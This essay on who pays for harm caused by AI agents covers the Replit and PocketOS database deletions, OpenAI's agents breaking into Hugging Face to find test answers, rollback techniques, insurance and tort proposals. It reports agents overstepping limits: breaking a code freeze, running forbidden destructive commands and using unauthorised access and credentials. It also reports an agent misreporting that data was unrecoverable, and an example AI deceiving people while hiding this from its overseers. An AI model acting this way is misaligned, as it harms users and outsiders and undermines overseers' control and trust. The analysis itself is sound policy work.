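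Agents can also harm people who have never dealt with the firm that made them. A banned user at least has a contract with the platform. If a company's agent wrongly tells a bank that a supplier is a fraud, the supplier has no contract with the agent's maker and may not even know an agent was involved. But the supplier never accepted the maker's terms, so a liability cap in those terms doesn't normally bind it.

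When many businesses use copies of the same agent, a mass error can be almost invisible. Suppose 5,000 shops use one agent to handle refunds, each shop makes 20 refunds a day, and an update causes the agent to send 1% of them to the wrong customer. The number of misdirected refunds each day is

5,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 1,000.

After three days there are 3,000 cases, but an average of only 0.6 per shop, so each affected shop will probably treat its case as a one-off. The agent's maker could see the pattern if it collected reports from all the shops, but it would still need the shops' records to find the affected customers.

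As in other AI supply chains, the model's maker, the firm that built the agent and the user can each blame the others. Two cases of deleted databases illustrate this.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the coding platform Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database that his live application depended on. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

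Replit's rollback function returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that this would not work for the database and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, as his posts in LatestLY show. Replit's documentation already said that a rollback included "any database changes", according to The Stack.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand instead of restoring it. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A language model can make confident claims about a backup without checking it, so the agent that caused the damage should never be the only source on whether the damage is reversible.

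Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and accepted that it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation, according to NDTV. The response was quick and fairly complete, although it came after Lemkin had described the episode to a large audience on X.

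Replit supplied both the agent and the platform that stored the data, so it alone was responsible for the missing safeguards. Nine months later, a similar deletion involved four companies.

### PocketOS's deleted bookings

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. During a routine job in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the volume contained the live database and its backups, and the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

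An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, which led to a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, which lacked any bookings made since. Rental firms had to reconstruct their reservations from card payments, calendars and emails, Particle News reports.

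Railway recovered the data a few days later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to cover the kind of command the agent had used. As at Replit, the first statement that the data was permanently lost was wrong, but this time it came from a company. Victims should therefore ask for a second recovery attempt, no matter who tells them the data can't be recovered.

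The delay already existed for people who deleted things through Railway's website. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company had designed the site to make destructive actions hard to do by accident and easy to undo. Agents tend to use the programming interface, which let a single command delete a volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, less than two weeks before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent was responsible, but the loss had already shown that the programming interface lacked the delay.

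Each of the four companies could have prevented the loss, and each has an argument for why it should not pay:

| Company | What it could have done | How it could deny responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained the model to stop when unsure | Others chose which tools and data the model could reach |
| Cursor | Blocked destructive commands until a person approved them | The model chose the command, and the customer supplied the access |
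| Railway | Delayed the deletion and kept backups elsewhere | The command came with a valid access key |
| PocketOS | Limited the key and kept a recent independent backup | It had told the agent not to do this |

The companies could make these arguments, but only some of the companies have spoken. Railway repaired the damage and changed its product, while Cursor and Anthropic had made no similar statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, called his account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, because the agent had produced text saying it had guessed. I wouldn't give this confession much weight, since a model can write a plausible explanation of an action without a reliable record of what caused it. Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude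 wiped a startup's database*. He also pointed out that Railway had been encouraging its customers to use coding agents.

The rental firms are in the weakest position. They pay PocketOS and may have no contract with the other three companies. Recovering the data did not compensate them for the hours they had spent rebuilding bookings. PocketOS is also a small business that might not survive claims from all its customers at once.

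### Ways to undo an agent's actions

The simplest way to undo an agent's actions is to restore a **snapshot**, a copy of the whole system at one moment. This also undoes everything else that happened after the snapshot was taken. Suppose a shop takes a snapshot at noon, an agent wrongly deletes 40 orders at 12:30, and customers place 300 new orders by two o'clock. Restoring the snapshot brings back the 40 orders but erases the 300.

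A log that lists each change, with the values before and after it, lets the shop restore the snapshot and then repeat every change except the agent's. This works only if the later changes don't depend on the mistake. If one of the deleted orders was for the last sofa in stock and another customer has since bought it, the shop can't restore the first order without cancelling the second.

A **transaction** avoids the need for repair by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, a bank transfer should never take money from one account without adding it to the other. Transactions work well within one database and can cover several, but the systems involved generally have to keep their records locked until all of them have confirmed that they can go ahead. A hotel, an airline and a bank will not keep their records locked for the three hours that someone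 else's agent might take to plan a trip.

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the **saga** for work that takes too long for a single transaction. A saga divides the job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that each take effect at once. Each has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ, that reverses what it did. If everything goes well, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.

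If the job fails after step j, the system works backwards through the steps it has finished:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For instance, if an agent cancels a booking before it requests a refund, the hotel may no longer have a record to match the payment to.

A compensating action offsets an earlier action but doesn't restore the exact state before it. If an agent books a seat on a flight and then cancels, the airline adds one seat to the number now available rather than resetting it to the number before the booking, because other passengers have booked seats in the meantime. Sagas therefore suit shared systems much better than snapshots do, but somebody has to work out a suitable reversal for every kind of action.

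### A booking, a payment and an email

Suppose a company asks its agent to arrange a dinner for 40 clients on 12 June, and the agent misreads the date as 12 July. It books a restaurant, pays a deposit of €2,000 and emails the invitations. An employee notices the mistake the next morning.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Book the restaurant | Cancel the booking | A €100 cancellation fee |
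| Pay the €2,000 deposit | Request a refund | A few days without the money |
| Email 40 clients | Send a correction | Clients have read the wrong date, and some have acted on it |

The agent works backwards, sending the correction, getting the deposit back and cancelling the booking. This saga has recovered €2,000, but if three clients have already bought non-refundable train tickets at €80 each, it can't recover their €240, so the company would have to compensate them. If the invitation had accidentally included another client's confidential prices, a second email couldn't undo the disclosure to 40 people.

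The order in which the agent acts can reduce this kind of loss. Imagine that the booking and the payment each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other. If the agent sends the emails first, the chance that it has invited people to a dinner it can't provide is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

or 19%. If it sends them last, the chance is zero, because it writes to nobody until the other two steps have worked. Agents should therefore leave the actions they can't undo until the end.

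That would not have caught the wrong date, because every step succeeded. The company could instead have held the emails for an hour or required an employee to approve them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar design, which sorts actions in advance into those that the system can fully reverse, partly reverse or not reverse at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. This sorting is difficult because the agent uses the same tool for a payment to a hotel, which may be easy to refund, and a payment to a swindler, which can't be recovered.

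Reversals can also go wrong. If the agent asks for the refund and a network fault loses the reply, it may ask again and be refunded twice, for a total of €4,000. The usual protection is to give each request a number and reuse that number on any retry, so that the restaurant's system recognises the repeat and ignores it. Many outside services support this, but an agent's maker can't force the rest to.

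### What researchers have measured

Several research systems apply sagas to agents, and they differ mainly in what works out the reversal. *SagaLLM* (2025) keeps each step's inputs, outputs and context, and uses them to reverse either a single failed step or a chain of connected ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM depends on a language model to find the inputs for its compensating actions, so the model could make a second mistake while repairing the first, such as refunding the wrong customer. RAC keeps a running list of compensating actions and carries them out in reverse order when something fails.

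STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud services, saves the state before each attempted repair and has a separate agent that undoes the attempt if it makes things worse. Its developers reported that it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier systems on two sets of test problems. The ability to undo repairs was only one of its features, so it may not explain all of this substantial improvement. The tests also took place in clouds that the researchers controlled, and didn't include actions that affect outsiders, such as sending emails or making payments.

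*POLAR* (2026) criticises both SagaLLM and STRATUS because people can check the planned reversal only after the agent has acted. Its own design sets out the recovery path beforehand. That seems to me the better approach for important actions, since an agent that can't describe how to reverse an action should probably ask before taking it. But a plan can't guarantee that the reversal will still be possible later, since a restaurant, for example, might stop giving refunds.

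None of these methods can reverse an action in somebody else's system without that system's help. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares earlier work on sagas and similar methods and concludes that a record on the agent's side isn't enough unless the outside service offers a way to cancel, recognises repeated requests or allows some other form of reversal. Agent libOS records what kind of rollback an action allows but doesn't carry it out, and it treats any compensating action as a new action that needs its own permission. This is sensible because an agent with unlimited power to undo things could do as much damage as the one that made the mistake.

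Research on the subject is also thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and work over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined, about 6%, offered any way to roll back. None tested whether an agent's outside actions could be reversed after its permission to act had expired. The 6% describes research, not commercial agents. The survey proposes that every outside action keep a link to the records that justified it. This would help with lookback reviews, because someone who later found a false record could list everything the agent did because of it.

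### The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in

No rollback could have fully reversed the break-in of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and didn't know it was happening.

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent of unknown origin. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned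 that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attacker, and it told the public the next day.

Hugging Face had therefore done much of the repair without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. It also reconstructed what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

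Hugging Face left some of the cleanup to its users, advising them to replace their access keys and check their accounts. Hardly any of them would claim compensation for such a small loss.

Hugging Face promised to contact any affected customers directly. It later said that someone had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Issuing new credentials stops further access but doesn't retrieve data that has already been copied. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

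In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests. It was notifying the owners of the services, so the account holders may have to depend on each service to tell them.

### Who paid Hugging Face

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help the platform's community build better defences, and for complete records of the agents' actions. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that he did not ask for cash. On 31 July he said the companies were having "good conversations", but it was unclear whether OpenAI would provide the computing power, according to Novak (2026) in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*.

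OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to cyber-defence models that it restricts to approved users. Its August account of its response lists many security measures but no payments. Pausing some training and delaying research cost OpenAI a lot, but none of that money went to the people its agents had harmed.

The $100 million Hugging Face sought was a proposal for future defences, not an estimate of its losses. In *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Ticong advises companies in Hugging Face's position to record staff time, outside help and disruption from the start. That would give them a figure for their losses that they could defend in court or negotiations.

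A lawsuit might still fail. American law lets victims of computer intrusions sue for the cost of responding to them, but the main provisions require somebody to have gained access intentionally. OpenAI can say that no person there intended the break-in, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue himself said he believed there was no malicious intent. Hugging Face could instead argue that OpenAI was careless, which doesn't require intent, but courts are often reluctant to make a company compensate a stranger for purely financial losses. The law was written for human intruders, and it's unclear how judges will apply it to software that broke in on its own while its owner was testing it.

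### The outside investigation

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), and METR and Redwood published their own reports the same day.

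This is much more than most firms disclose after an error. OpenAI admitted, for example, that one of its teams had noticed some unauthorised activity by agents in late May, and that with hindsight some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also said that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but had not been running on these tests.

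As in the American foreclosure review, however, the company that caused the harm chose the investigators. METR and Redwood reduced this problem by publishing their own findings and the terms on which they worked. They investigated the models' behaviour, so they could explain why the agents attacked without determining what the victims had lost or who should pay them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost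 control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has had similar incidents, so he has a point about the other labs. But a widespread problem is also more foreseeable, which could help the state's case.

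California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its law against unfair business practices. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. If the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the penalty would be

53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000,

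which OpenAI would barely notice. If it counted 100,000 misled users instead, the penalty would be $500 million.

Hugging Face might receive nothing in either case. The state asks for restitution, but only of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. A customer who paid for a subscription because of a false safety promise might qualify. The wages that Hugging Face paid its staff to rebuild its systems never went to OpenAI, so OpenAI has nothing to give back. Evidence from the lawsuit might still support a later claim by someone the agents harmed.

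### The European Commission's plans

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions to Anthropic concern a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and it could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the three organisations would not receive that money.

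*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption protects tests of unreleased models. If they are right, OpenAI would have fewer duties under the Act over an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face than over a released one that did the same thing. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, where a failure harms nobody else, but it is much harder to defend once an experiment has reached another company's computers.

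## Proposed duties for firms that deploy advanced AI

California's lawsuit and the Commission's inquiries may change how OpenAI tests its agents, but neither is likely to pay the people those agents harmed. No general law yet makes an AI firm put right a mass error. Human rights standards, product recalls and financial regulation contain most of the parts such a law would need. Together they suggest that a firm should:

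- search for everyone it harmed, without waiting for complaints
- restore them fully by a deadline
- pay each of them a fixed sum without asking for proof of loss
- let an outsider check the repair
- secure the money in advance

### What binds AI firms today

The broadest of these standards is the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Principle 22 asks a business that finds it has harmed people to provide a remedy or cooperate in one, whether or not anybody has complained. Principle 31 sets out what makes a complaints process outside the courts effective. It should be:

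- legitimate, so that people trust it and neither side can interfere with it
- accessible, including to people who face barriers of language or cost
- predictable, with a known procedure and a rough time for each stage
- equitable, so that people have the information and advice they need to argue on fair terms
- transparent about the progress of each case and about results overall
- compatible with human rights in its outcomes
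- a source of lessons for preventing future harm
- based on dialogue with the people it serves, if a business helps to run it

Meta closed Jasmine Ault's appeal within minutes without telling her which rule her Facebook account had broken. An appeal like that is hardly equitable, but the principles are voluntary, so she can't enforce them.

The EU's AI Act will be binding, but it requires less. *Article 20* (European Commission) requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell distributors and the organisations using it. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities. The article doesn't require the provider to tell or compensate the people the system harmed. The EU has postponed this and other rules in the Act until at least December 2027.

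Product recall law does more for individuals. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify registered owners and fix their cars for free. EU rules that took effect in December 2024 generally give consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and a refund. Both regimes cover dangerous products, however, and a wrongly closed account isn't dangerous to its owner in that sense.

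The closest model is the power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to order a whole industry to run a redress scheme. The FCA can use this power if firms have widely broken their obligations and customers have suffered losses that a court would compensate. The last condition would seriously limit the power if lawmakers copied it for AI. American courts rarely compensate banned users, so a US regulator could do little until Congress or a state gave those users a right to compensation.

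| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds today |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Remedy for harm that a business finds it has caused | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Fixing or withdrawing the system | Nobody until December 2027, then providers of high-risk AI |
| Product recall law | Notice, and a repair, replacement or refund | Makers and sellers of products, including products that contain AI |
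| FCA redress powers | Finding and paying customers | Financial firms, including those that use AI |

The newer AI commitments cover preventing and reporting harm. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe how the labs test for dangerous capabilities and when they add safeguards, but none is known to promise injured people a repair or a payment. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed, under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps would not reopen a wrongly closed account. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks and incident reports, and an Illinois law adds yearly audits from 2028. Fines under such laws don't go to the people harmed.

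### Finding people who never complained

Between 2007 and 2024, many British lenders failed to tell car buyers important facts about their loans, such as the commission that dealers earned on them. The FCA's *PS26/3* (2026) sets up a scheme to compensate those customers. Macfarlanes' *Motor finance redress* explains that the lenders themselves must search their old records for affected loans, work out the compensation by a method the FCA chose, and contact the customers. This is a lookback review that a regulator can enforce. The scheme covers about 12.1 million loan agreements, according to CMS's *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme*.

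A platform could find the people it banned more easily than a lender can find customers from paper records and 2007 addresses, because the platform usually has their current email addresses. It could also pay them more reliably, by putting the money straight into a business's account when it reopens the account. The FCA assumes that only 75% of eligible customers will take up the lenders' offer, which would leave about three million agreements without compensation.

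Searching this widely is expensive. Geldards' *Motor Finance Redress Scheme* gives the estimated cost as £7.5 billion in compensation plus £1.6 billion to run the scheme, which is 21p in running costs for every pound customers receive. That compares well with the American foreclosure review, where consultants cost about 55 cents for every dollar borrowers received. The FCA argues that a single scheme is the quickest and most cost-effective way to pay people, and handling millions of separate complaints would surely cost more.

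A firm can search widely for customers it harmed without paying everyone whose case it checks. Under the motor finance redress scheme, the FCA requires lenders to contact only people who complained and people to whom they owe money. This limit helps address the concern of some in the industry that broad schemes reward the wrong people. Credit Connect's *FCA publishes redress scheme for the motor finance sector* quotes a warning that if the scheme paid customers who had lost nothing, the only real winners would be claims companies and the law firms that represent claimants. Proactive searches should also leave claims companies with less to do, since customers don't need to pay someone to find a claim the lender has already found.

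### Restoring everything by a deadline

Under Principle 31, a firm need only give a rough timetable, so it could comply with a very slow one. The FCA's scheme is stricter. Geldards reports that lenders must issue decisions within three months of identifying compensation, and that the FCA set fixed dates for starting on newer and older loans.

Those dates have slipped because four challengers took the scheme to the Upper Tribunal, which suspended parts of it in July 2026 on terms they had agreed with the FCA. The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders don't have to pay until it ends, according to *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026). By then, someone who took out an affected loan in 2007 will have waited almost 20 years.

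A law for AI firms could avoid some of this delay by setting separate deadlines for restoration and payment. A firm that wins its legal challenge after reopening 50,000 people's accounts can close them again, but if it has already paid those people, it will probably never get the money back. It therefore makes sense to let a firm postpone payments during a challenge, but not restoration.

Under Principle 24, a business that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A platform would therefore begin with accounts it was about to erase, accusations it had sent to the police and businesses that were losing customers, rather than with the users who had the most followers.

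The deadline also has to cover everything that followed from the ban. Some people told the Oversight Board that they had opened new Instagram or Facebook accounts to pay for access to Meta's support staff, but Meta disabled those too because banned users may not open new accounts. A firm that clears someone of the original violation should also clear them of evading the ban.

Firms can fairly object that a deadline would push them to reopen dangerous accounts without checking them. The law could allow more time for accounts with a specific sign of danger, as long as a person reviews each one and the firm tells the owner about the delay. A deadline also won't work unless the firm has enough staff to meet it, as the Dutch childcare scheme showed.

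### Paying without proof of loss

Xiao and colleagues found that compensation is rare after AI incidents. A fixed sum would reach many more people because they would not have to prove anything. The Guiding Principles list compensation among the possible remedies but don't recommend fixed sums. A better precedent is a 2004 EU regulation that set payments of €250 to €600 for flights that airlines cancel at short notice, unless extraordinary circumstances are to blame. A passenger who didn't mind the wait gets the same payment as one who missed a meeting. People with larger losses would still need the option of an individual assessment, as in the public schemes.

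A harder problem is that a firm that has to pay whenever it admits an error will admit fewer errors. Suppose it owes €100 for each ban it reverses. If it wrongly rejects 10,000 valid appeals, it saves €1 million. To remove this temptation, an outside reviewer could check a random share q of the rejected appeals and charge the firm a penalty P for each one it should have accepted. Rejecting a valid appeal then costs the firm more than it saves when

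q × P > €100.

If the reviewer checks 10% of rejections, the penalty has to exceed €1,000. Without outside checks, a fixed payment could make the appeals process worse.

### Letting an outsider check the repair

The United Nations' commentary on Principle 31 argues that a business can't legitimately be the sole judge of complaints against it. It recommends that the business and the people it harmed try to agree on a solution, and that an independent third party decide if they can't. Britain already applies a similar idea to financial firms. The FCA can make a firm pay for a review by an independent expert and can choose the expert itself, whereas the American foreclosure review let firms choose.

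An audit does little good if nobody has to act on its findings. Xiao and colleagues point out that New York City's law on AI in hiring requires employers to publish audit results but not to correct any bias found. An outside reviewer who finds 1,000 accounts still locked by mistake, for example, should be able to order the firm to unlock them.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that technical investigations of an AI failure can require access to the underlying model, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security. But checking whether a shop has recovered its customers, listings and good standing requires only the account records from before and after the error. A reviewer would need to examine the model only to determine what caused the error, and a regulator could limit that work to a few people bound by confidentiality.

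### How insurers treat AI losses

Victims also need the firm to have money left to compensate them. The firm could set funds aside, get a bank guarantee or buy insurance, but insurance has become harder to rely on.

Trout and colleagues describe most insurance for AI losses as "silent coverage", meaning it comes from ordinary policies that never mention AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in a larger market for AI insurance. Still, silent coverage is a problem for victims, because the insurer can dispute after the harm whether the policy covers it.

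Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. A firm whose AI falsely accused its customers of fraud could therefore lose cover for their claims. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers have filed their own exclusions and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

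Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Many companies may not have noticed these exclusions. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she has a product to promote.

Insurers that cover cyberattacks have been more accommodating. They are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. If an agent closes thousands of accounts using access its owner gave it, that may not count as one. General liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses such as missed sales, so a firm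 can hold both kinds of policy and still be uninsured for an ordinary mass error.

Some specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Even an insurance policy that clearly covers AI may not specify whether a mass error counts as one loss or many. Suppose a bug costs 50,000 customers €400 each, €20 million in total, and the firm has to bear the first €10,000 of every claim. The insurer pays nothing if each customer's loss is a separate claim, but €19.99 million if all the losses are a single claim. Insurers and the owners of the World Trade Center had a similar dispute, worth billions of dollars, over whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one event or two. A law that required insurance would have to settle this in advance, or firms could comply by buying policies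 that pay nothing for errors like the one above.

### Harm too large for the firm to pay

Insurance and savings could cover most wrongful bans, but not the damage if an AI system helped terrorists make a biological weapon. The threat of being sued also doesn't deter a firm properly if the damage would far exceed what the firm is worth.

Suppose a lab worth $50 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm to society is

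0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

but the lab can lose no more than everything it has, so its own average loss is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

A $200 million safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society but a bad investment for the lab.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). He was due to present the same framework in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

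Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the more usual rule, it pays only if it was careless. Weil argues that negligence would make labs adopt established safety practices but give them no reason to invent better ones, which are needed because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it should discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can directly subsidise research with wider benefits. That's persuasive if courts measure harm accurately, but a lab can't charge for all the good its products do, so full liability without the subsidies could still stop some worthwhile work.

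Even under strict liability, a firm can't pay more than it has, so Weil would also require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A lab could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. This brings in a more cautious decision-maker before any harm occurs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes a similar case from the history of nuclear power, where he sees insurers as a kind of regulator that studies risks and encourages safer design. He doesn't claim that they can fully replace government regulation.

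At present, though, insurers couldn't do this for the worst risks. A $50 million policy would cover 0.005% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurers also depend on their customers' accidents being mostly unrelated. But three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day.

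### Industry funds and government backing

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. As Trout and colleagues describe the system, it now has three layers:

1. Ordinary insurance covers roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident.
2. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion.
3. The government takes responsibility for anything beyond that.

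When companies share the cost of harm, each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI labs could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would also pay for safety research and set standards for members. If a lab went bankrupt after a disaster, the rest of the industry could pay what that lab still owed the victims.

Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act because it caps what companies owe and leaves society to bear the rest. He argues that the cap was more defensible for nuclear reactors because engineers know how to make them safe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a related concern that state-backed compensation can encourage recklessness and leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds more support for such compensation where the state takes part in or benefits from the risky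 activity. Trout and colleagues respond that a government can demand security measures and fees in return for its backing, and that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit.

The disagreement over capped funds is partly about whether the aim is to compensate victims or prevent harm. A capped fund pays victims far more reliably than a lawsuit against a bankrupt lab, but it gives the lab less reason to prevent a disaster that would exceed the cap. A government could set up the fund and still encourage prevention by charging riskier labs more and leaving them liable for as much as they can pay.

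### Weil's case for punishing near misses

Weil's most original proposal would charge labs for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. The argument runs as follows:

1. A firm can pay for ordinary accidents, so ordinary damages make it take those accidents into account.
2. It can't pay for a catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt it or the courts might no longer be working.
3. A court therefore has to charge the firm for the catastrophic risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.
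4. The charge should equal the average harm from the catastrophe that the system might have caused.
5. Firms that expect such charges will reduce the risk before they deploy a system.

His example is an AI system that recruits people for a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The punitive damages are

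0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

or $20 million for each participant on top of the $100,000.

Trout rejects this approach in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), arguing in part that it would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court has indicated that multiples of ten or more will seldom be acceptable. Weil admits that courts have resisted high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, but he points to some favourable precedents and suggests legislation. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit, although courts might be more willing to accept a penalty that a legislature had set.

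Trout also doubts that courts could find accidents that reliably signal a larger danger. Some accidents are fairly easy to classify. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to find the answers to a test, and more capable agents could plausibly do something much worse for similar reasons. Discord's bug, which banned people over pictures of chessboards, isn't evidence of catastrophic risk. Many incidents will fall in between, and the punishment would depend on a jury's guess.

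If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and if it chose 2%, they would be $20 billion. Trout concludes that the awards would be too unpredictable to make firms more careful. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess earlier with less evidence. Weil is right about the timing, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, while a bad estimate by one jury could bankrupt a firm.

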